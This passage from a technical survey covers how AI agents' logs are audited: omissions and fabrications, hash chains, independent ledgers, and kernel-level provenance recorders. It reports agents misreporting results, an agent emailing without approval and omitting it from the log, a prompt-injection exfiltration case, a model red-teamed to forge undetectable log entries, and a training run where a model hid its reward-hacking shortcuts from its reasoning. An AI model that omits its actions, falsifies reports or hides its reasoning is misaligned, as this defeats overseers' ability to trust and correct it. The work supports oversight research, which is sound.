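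Three language models then read the 140 logs. With each log, they received the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written. They had to reconstruct the agent's steps, identify the fault and determine whether the agent had fixed it, quoting passages as evidence.

Human annotators also labeled each passage as either corroborated or narration, meaning only the agent's own account. A fixed rule assigned the same labels based on the passage's location in the log. In one log, a tool's output listed a test file as unchanged, and the model then wrote "All checks pass". The rule labeled the tool's output as corroborated and the model's statement as narration. The annotators agreed with the rule on 82 of 100 passages.

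In a separate test, a script altered copies of 115 logs by removing an entry, changing one or adding a false one. The readers saw altered and original copies separately and had to identify the altered ones. Twenty people did the same task.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Corroborated by the rule | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
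| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People | 11 of 14 runs | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at finding the fault, but they overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. The rule itself was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had copied into its own log. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from the two items the harness had not written.

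Gemini flags 85% of altered logs, but it also raises many false alarms. If someone altered 10 of 100 logs, Gemini would flag about 8 or 9 of those 10, but also about 38 of the 90 unaltered logs, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct. Claude Sonnet 5 would give about ten warnings, half of them correct, and miss the other five altered logs.

Missing entries were especially hard to notice. DeepSeek flagged 22% of logs with an entry removed and 20% of unaltered logs. People noticed 16 of 46 omissions. A stronger model might catch more of the omissions that leave a contradiction in the log, but a careful omission need not leave one.

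### Why a hash chain doesn't help

Developers often protect logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short value computed from some data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the hash. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Suppose a harness logs three calls in a hash chain, "read", "delete" and "reply", and someone later removes "delete". The hash of "reply" depends on the removed entry, so the chain no longer verifies. But if the harness never logs "delete", it computes the hash of "reply" directly from the hash of "read", and the shorter chain is valid. Signatures don't reveal the missing call either, because they authenticate only the entries that the harness signed.

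Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by modifying aider. In 14 runs, the modified version left the model's first reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and "every test passes". The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They then asked two of the models directly whether each log was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 logs with the added paragraph, probably because they reported a test run without any test output. It rejected only 7 of the 14 logs with the missing reply, and it also rejected 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 logs with the missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither model could reliably detect the omission.

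A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Nian and colleagues rate integrity on a scale that runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained logs to signed ones, but even a signed log could be missing half the agent's actions.

An ordinary crash can also leave an incomplete log with a valid chain. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that checks each tool call against an organization's policy and saves its decision before answering. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of simulated fault and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client had exactly one record. Shaw then let the database confirm each record before that record was safely on disk. Crashes in five such runs erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain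 still verified. Shaw detected the losses only because the test client had kept its own list.

Saving first can cause the opposite mismatch. In Shaw's main test, 4,548 recorded decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline and 287 got no answer. An "allow" entry therefore doesn't prove that the call ran. Saving first also doesn't capture calls that a harness makes without requesting a decision from the service.

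Numbering the entries can reveal a gap, but not if the harness assigns the numbers and skips an event without using one. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. Each would number the events on its own channel, so removing an entry later would leave a gap in the numbers. An event on a channel without a recorder would still leave no trace.

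### A ledger on both sides of the harness

Dai and colleagues built a second writer that sits outside the harness and keeps its own record of the same run. They placed it where the harness communicates with the model and where the harness acts on the computer, because a harness has to do both.

1. A proxy, a program that relays messages, passes every request from the harness to the model and every reply back, and stores a copy.
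2. The sandbox in which the agent works records each process that starts and each file that changes. Dai and colleagues later added each process's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, with 0 normally meaning success.
3. Both kinds of record go into a database, called the ledger, whose writers can add rows but not change them. The rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
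4. Another small program copies the harness's log while the harness is writing it, so later edits to the log are visible.
5. After the run, a script divides the log into units, such as a reply from the model, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. It compares them with what the proxy stored.

A hash chain is more useful here, because it protects entries that the harness didn't write.

Searching the harness's log for each unit in the ledger finds omissions. The reverse search finds fabrications and also rewritten entries, whose new wording has no match in the ledger. If Ana's agent corrected a date in notes.txt, the result might look like this constructed example.

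| Unit | In the ledger | In the harness's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to read notes.txt | Yes | Yes | None |
| Call to edit notes.txt | Yes | No | Omission |
| "I corrected the date." | Yes | Yes | None |
| "I also checked the other dates." | No | Yes | Fabrication |

Some differences are harmless. For example, a harness may log a tool's last output without sending it to the model, perhaps because the run has ended. The script therefore has a short list of exemptions. These depend on an entry's position in the log, not its wording, so adding a certain phrase to a false entry can't exempt it.

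The rules for each log format take 15 to 26 lines of code, and the rest of the system takes about 230. The proxy added roughly a millisecond to each model call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the system kept each version. Storing only the necessary content would have taken 1.08 times as much space as the logs.

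### How many alterations the comparison found

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider modified to write false logs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered logs from new runs, in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs with three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs with the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

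For the second row, Dai and colleagues wrote the matching rules without these logs in mind, but added some of the exemptions after reading them. With only the exemptions named in advance, the comparison would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. The comparison's 109 successes were 43 of 44 omissions, 28 of 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications.

The third row is the best evidence because Dai and colleagues committed every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but these were calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, Dai and colleagues compared each of 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the script flagged all 199.

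They also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine passage from the log succeeded because the script checked only whether the ledger contained that passage. A one-line change to a stricter version of the script stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but that version also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline logs.

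Giving the ledger to the models reading the logs helped much less than comparing it mechanically. The models named the fault about as often with the ledger as without it. Much of what they quoted from it was the agent's own words, and the ledger could be used to confirm only that the agent had written those words, not whether they were true.

### What the ledger cannot show

A harness can give the model and the log the same false result. Dai and colleagues modified mini-SWE-agent to replace the output of a failed test with a passing result before it reached the model or the log, so the model-side record also contained the false result. Exit codes revealed the substitution in all 11 runs in which the harness replaced a failed test's output, and caused no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

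An exit code does not show what a program printed. If a harness alters the last tool output, the ledger has no copy of the original text because that output never goes back to the model. One of the two missed alterations, out of 66, was such a case, in which a test result was changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The fabrication check also ignores prompts that the harness writes, so it would miss a false entry placed among them.

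The ledger can be trusted only if its operator is honest, because the operator could rewrite the database. The company that provides the model may hold another copy of the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 192 of 268 copies for one and 234 of 316 for the other. These also matched, but the remaining calls could not be checked against a record outside the operator's control.

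The tests covered programming tasks that took no more than seven minutes, inside a sandbox that recorded local processes and files. An agent that books a flight or changes a customer's account has its main effect on another company's computer. The ledger could show that the model requested the change, and perhaps the service's reply, but establishing what the service did requires a record from the service. For effects on the local machine, kernel events can serve as an outside record.

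### Two histories with the same records

Zhao proves that some claims about an agent can't be confirmed from its own log, however carefully an auditor reads it. The proof considers possible worlds, which are complete histories of what happened and what was recorded over a period. The auditor's rule returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

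Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In world 1, the agent sends emails a and b, both approved. In world 2, it also sends email c without approval and omits it from its log.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

A rule must return the same verdict for identical records, as with Ana's backup and Ben's theft. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

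Signing the log does not reveal the missing call c, because the agent signs the same two entries whether or not it made c. Storing a hash of the log with an outside party does not reveal it either, since the hash would also be the same. The hash would expose later changes to the two entries, but not the omission of c, which was never logged.

The missing fact here is an event, unlike Ben's purpose, and a mail gateway run by another team could have recorded it. The gateway's log would list two emails in world 1 and three in world 2, so the auditor could tell the worlds apart.

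Zhao's proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never record actions that didn't happen. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can both omit real actions and record invented ones. Allowing invented entries would only add possible worlds, so it would not make any claim easier to confirm. The proof also assumes that the independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited team can't alter that record.

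### Four emails and three log entries

In Zhao's constructed example, a firm's agent may email an attachment outside the firm only after a signed-in person approves the recipient and the attachment. A separate authorization server records each approval. An auditor checks the March emails.

The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three such emails. The mail gateway's log shows four from the agent's account, and the authorization server has no approval for the fourth.

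The gateway identifies only the account, which a person might also have used, so we cannot conclude that the agent broke the policy and hid the evidence.

| Who sent the fourth email | Is the agent's log missing an entry? | Did the agent break the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, by a route that its log doesn't cover | Yes | Yes |
| The agent, but the log dropped the entry | Yes | Yes |
| A person using the agent's account | No | No |

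The first two answers in the last column assume that the authorization server's log is complete. If it had lost entries, the approval might have existed. Even with a complete log, no verdict on the fourth email is possible until another record shows who sent it. The gateway could provide that record by also logging which program connected to it, or the firm could give the agent an account that nobody else can use.

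If the gateway had recorded that the agent sent the email, that record and the complete approval log would be enough to contradict the firm's claim about March, even if records of other emails were missing. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence about every email the agent sent, including any that nobody has noticed.

An agent's log and an email gateway's log can match and still both miss an email. Suppose both list the same three approved emails. If the agent could also use a web mail service, it might have sent a fourth without going through the gateway, and neither log would show it. The gateway's independent record can support a claim about all the agent's relevant emails only if none can bypass the gateway. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, acknowledges that its recorder also misses any action that bypasses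 the gateway.

Zhao's example is a teaching case, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real audit. But it is practical in some settings to ensure that nothing bypasses the recorder. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a private network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection got out any other way. A firm could similarly record an agent's email by blocking every route from its machine except the gateway, though an agent that needs general web access would be harder to confine.

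## Linking an agent's instructions to system events

When Ana asks an agent to edit notes.txt, she types a request, the model may write a plan, and its tool calls may come with explanations. If she edited the file herself, the computer would have no record of why. The request, plan and explanations pass between the harness and the model, so a recorder can capture them and try to link them to the system calls that follow. Someone who found a change to notes.txt could then look up the request that led to it.

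The kernel doesn't link system calls to an agent's instructions. A call to open a file, for example, contains no reference to the model reply that prompted it, so a recorder has to infer the link afterward or attach an identifier that is passed along with the agent's work.

### Matching replies to system calls

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder of the same name that takes the first approach and requires no changes to the agent. The recorder uses BPF programs (also called eBPF programs) to collect two streams of events. It captures the conversation by attaching probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the harness's network traffic, where the text is readable. It captures the effects by recording new processes and selected system calls, such as those that open files and make network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent's process and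 its descendants.

AgentSight links a model's reply to later events using three signals:

- Process ancestry: the process that made the call descends from the agent.
- Closeness in time: the call came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching arguments: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the call.

Suppose the model's reply contains an instruction for the harness to run `./archive.sh`, the script that copies 2,000 files. The signals would apply to the script's effects as follows.

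| Event, and time after the reply | Ancestry | Time | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell starts archive.sh, 40 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The script opens its first file, 60 ms | Yes | Yes | No |
| A helper service writes a file for the script, 80 ms | No | Yes | No |
| The script opens its last file, 9 seconds | Yes | No | No |

Only the first event matches on all three. Ancestry alone shows that the last event belongs to the agent, but not which of the agent's replies led to it. The filter drops the helper service's write.

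Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each three times with the AgentSight recorder and three times without it. AgentSight increased the running time by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested AgentSight on three similar tasks and measured increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%.

Three case studies show how the combined record can be used. In one, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model that checks the linked events for risks flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. In another, a research agent kept retrying a failed search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, six coding agents delayed one another by locking the same files.

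Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong reply, so their statement that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships" is too strong. The signals make a link plausible, and the second model's explanation is a further inference from that link.

### An old race in a new recorder

AgentSight monitors system calls with kprobes, which run when the processor reaches a chosen point in the kernel's code. If a kprobe reads a file name from the program's memory at the start of a call, AgentSight has the same argument race as the monitors that Garfinkel described. This is an inference from the design, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it.

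The race would be more harmful in AgentSight because it also uses the arguments to link system events to the model's replies. Suppose the model asks to read notes.txt, the probe reads "notes.txt", and the kernel opens plans.txt. The false name matches the model's reply, so the wrong entry looks better supported than it would in an ordinary log. Collecting the inode after the kernel's lookup would prevent this error.

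The record of the conversation has a different weakness because it depends on encryption functions that run inside the harness's own process. If a harness uses an encryption library that the recorder doesn't cover, its conversation goes unrecorded until someone attaches probes to the right functions, although Zheng and colleagues describe AgentSight's observation points as tamper-proof. Dai and colleagues avoided this dependence on the harness for their ledger by forcing all traffic through an outside proxy.

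### When several processes fit

Time and arguments are unreliable for matching processes to instructions when agents work in parallel. For example, one harness might run two sub-agents for Ana that both start `python report.py` within 200 milliseconds of each other. The two processes have the same ancestry, similar start times and identical arguments, so none of AgentSight's signals distinguishes them.

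Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, argue that a recorder should leave such cases unresolved, because blaming one agent for another's action can do more harm than admitting a gap. Their system takes a logged command s and finds K(s), the set of recorded processes that fit the command and started soon after it, by default within three seconds. It then applies this rule:

link(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and otherwise no link

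It links the command to process r only if r is the sole candidate. It marks even this link as inferred and non-causal, so that readers don't mistake it for something the kernel recorded.

The rule works only if the recorder has captured all the candidates. If it missed one of the two `python report.py` processes, the other would be the only candidate for both commands, and one of the links would be false. Wong and Chen confirmed with artificial event streams that their system creates such false links. They also offer a collector that runs on several operating systems, but it checks for processes at intervals, so it can miss short-lived ones. On Linux, it increased the median running time of three test workloads by 62% to 409%.

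*Soei* (2026) describes a system for supervising several coding agents and reports tests in which timing alone couldn't establish which session had produced a given version of a file.

A simpler way to separate agents is to run each session in its own container. King, Zhang and colleagues did this in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) and traced every process in each container. They checked 30 sessions, run three at a time, and found none of the 8,240 recorded events in the wrong session's log. This method identifies the session an event came from, but not the request within that session. It also doesn't suit an agent that is built into a desktop application or was already running when tracing began.

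*AgentSpy* (2026) similarly treats a run as a whole. It logs the system calls of an agent and all its subprocesses, then compares runs by the files, commands and network hosts involved. If an agent performs the same task twice and reads a certain file in only one of the runs, that file stands out without anyone having to determine which model reply led to the read.

King and colleagues also tested whether using the two kinds of record together improves attack detection. They collected 4,047 sessions, some with planted attacks, and trained or prompted ten detectors. Combining kernel records with the agent's conversation and tool descriptions gave the best result for all ten detectors when the training data included the same types of attack. For attack types absent from that data, the combination was best for seven.

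Whether detectors did better with application records or kernel records depended on the attack. For attacks that quietly copied secrets into a log, they averaged 0.59 from application records and 0.98 from kernel records, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For attacks that manipulated the text an agent retrieved, they averaged 0.91 from application records and 0.70 from kernel records.

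These scores measure how well a detector recognizes suspicious sessions, not whether it links each event to the right request. Detectors can also learn irrelevant features of the harness. One detector scored only 0.66 on sessions from a different harness, mainly because it relied on the number of files in /tmp, and the original harness always wrote files there.

### A job that runs after the agent exits

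Suppose Ana asks her agent to copy her notes to another disk every night. The agent writes a script, adds it to the system scheduler and exits. At two in the morning, the scheduler starts the script.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | Ana's request and the tool calls that created the job | The scheduler's start of the script, and everything the script does |
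| Kernel log | The agent writing the files, and the scheduler later running the script | Which request led to the files |
| AgentSight | Ana's request, and the agent writing the files | The nightly run |

AgentSight misses the nightly run because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent's process. Even if AgentSight recorded the scheduler, the delay would still be far longer than half a second.

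The kernel log is more useful because a provenance graph built from it can connect the script to the agent's process through the file. But if Ana made twenty requests in that session, the graph has one node for all of them. The scheduler may also set the login identifier to Ana's, as it would if she had written the job herself.

Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe for this case. Like AgentSight, it reads the conversation at the encryption functions. But when a new prompt goes to the model, AgentLoupe also assigns a number, called a label, to the thread that sent it. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

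1. A new process or thread inherits its parent's label.
2. A file takes the label of a process that writes to it. AgentLoupe stores this label with the file's inode, not its name.
3. A process takes a file's label when it opens or executes that file.
4. When a process sends data over a network connection, AgentLoupe stores its label with the socket, and a process that receives the data takes the label.

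The agent's script therefore has a label when the agent exits. The scheduler gets that label when it opens the agent's files, so the night's events can be traced to Ana's request. The delay doesn't matter because AgentLoupe doesn't need to match times.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on a harmful scheduled job. It recorded 165 log entries and connected the original request to the job's later network activity. In their only other case study, one session wrote instructions into a file that a later session followed, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. They concluded from AgentSight's design that it would miss both connections, but they did not run it on either case.

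AgentLoupe added 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7% to the running time of three tasks. With label spreading switched off, the figures were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%, so spreading labels accounted for most of the added time. A recorder can't make a task faster, so the negative figure shows that small differences between these averages of five runs may be due to chance.

### How far a label should spread

A label shows that a process accessed a file, not that the file influenced what the process did next. If a program opens one labelled file and then writes 50 unrelated ones, all 50 get the label. Without limits, this would lead to dependency explosion.

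AgentLoupe's main limitation is that each independent prompt starts a new label. Suppose an agent opens a file from last week's session and takes on the file's label. When Ana types a new request, AgentLoupe gives the agent a new label and records a reference to the old one. An investigator can follow the reference, but the two requests remain separate in the log.

Labels spread only through the four routes above. AgentLoupe blocks older labels from replacing newer ones and labels from crossing between sessions, but it logs each blocked transfer so that the connection stays visible. Users can exclude certain sources or make labels expire.

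Resetting the label at each prompt suits an agent, which receives prompts regularly, but seems less suitable for the scheduler, which never receives one. After opening the agent's job, the scheduler might pass the label to unrelated jobs it starts later. An expiry time would help, but one short enough to keep the label off the next day's jobs would also lose the link to a monthly job.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that dependency explosion is still a risk and that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses true ones. Two successful cases are too few to estimate these error rates. A proper test would need many ordinary tasks in which the researchers already knew the source of every change.

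*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) passes on a label only after a read or write has finished and moved some data, so failed attempts and unused files create no links. AgentLoupe, by contrast, labels a process that opens a labelled file, even if the process never reads it. Agent-Warden is less strict about child processes, passing a child's label to its parent when the child exits, even if the parent never used the child's output.

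How a recorder stores its labels also matters. If it keeps them in a table of inode numbers, it has to clear the entry when someone deletes the file, or the next file with that number will inherit the label. One version of Agent-Warden avoids this by attaching the label to the kernel's own inode object in memory. But the label disappears when the computer restarts, or when the kernel removes the object to free memory. Ana's nightly job would lose its connection to her request after the first restart.

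Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to running time. It correctly traced a prepared chain of events through a renamed file in all 30 runs for each combination of two storage methods and two processor types. The runs show that it is consistent, but they all used the same scenario. It misses changes to mapped memory and operations queued through io_uring. It also doesn't record prompts, so an investigator could trace a file to Ana's agent but would need another log to find the request.

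### What a request proves

If an instruction is linked to the correct system events, its text can answer questions that the system calls can't. Suppose Ana asked an agent to summarize notes.txt and the agent deleted the file. The kernel's record shows a deletion under Ana's account. Her message contains no request to delete the file, so an investigator would look for an error or other instructions.

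A single captured message from the harness to the model can contain Ana's words, the harness's own instructions, earlier tool results and the text of a web page. A label that points to this message doesn't show which part prompted the action.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that records the chain from a model call through a tool to its effect. The chain links records to each other, and the paper does not claim that it shows which text caused the action. The paper contrasts this with AttriGuard, which replays an altered version of the agent's situation to infer whether a tool call stems from the user's intent or from untrusted text. Such a replay could provide better evidence than the position of words in a prompt, but the result would still be an inference about the model.

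Even Ana's exact words show only what she asked for, not why, because Ben could use the same words to commit a theft. A request also doesn't settle what the person authorized. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an agent's credentials determine what it can do, which may be much more than its task permits. Asking an agent to "update the project" doesn't by itself authorize it to edit a coworker's record, even if the login allows it. A log that contains the request, the tool call and a successful result would be technically complete, but the coworker could still reasonably object to the edit.

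Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent used tools and 37 described a record of its actions. Only 17 clearly described the limits of its authority, and 6 described a check before a consequential action. One person did most of the classification, the sample wasn't random, and the systems may have controls that their developers didn't publish. The counts therefore measure documentation and don't show how often agents exceed their authority.

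An approval is better evidence of authorization than the original request if the log includes what the person was shown. For a flight booking, Shi and DiFranzo recommend displaying the exact itinerary, the final price, the travelers and any restrictions before the purchase. If the screen only asked "Shall I proceed?", we can't tell from Ana's "yes" which flight or price she had in mind. A complete screen would make it harder for her to claim that she hadn't been told the details, but she could still have clicked without reading them. Shi and DiFranzo's study contains no data from users, so it can't show how often people do this.

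### The agent's own explanation

Some models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the reasoning reads, "I need to open settings.conf to check the time zone." The kernel's record can confirm that the agent opened the file, and a later edit to the time zone would make the explanation more credible. But the agent's own account is the only record of its purpose.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

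*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, shortcuts came up in the reasoning about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

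This was a small training run and not part of any model that Google released, so the percentages don't apply to agents in use. But the result shows that a model can stop mentioning a behavior while continuing it, so an auditor should not treat a behavior's absence from the reasoning as evidence that it didn't happen. Google gave the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

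Written reasoning may become less useful even if developers avoid this mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models perform without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Improvements in the underlying model and some changes to its design made models better at working without written reasoning, and further training could make them better at controlling what they write. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A recorder that captures all of an agent's reasoning could therefore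 provide less evidence about a newer model than about an older one, while its record of the files the agent changed would be just as informative.
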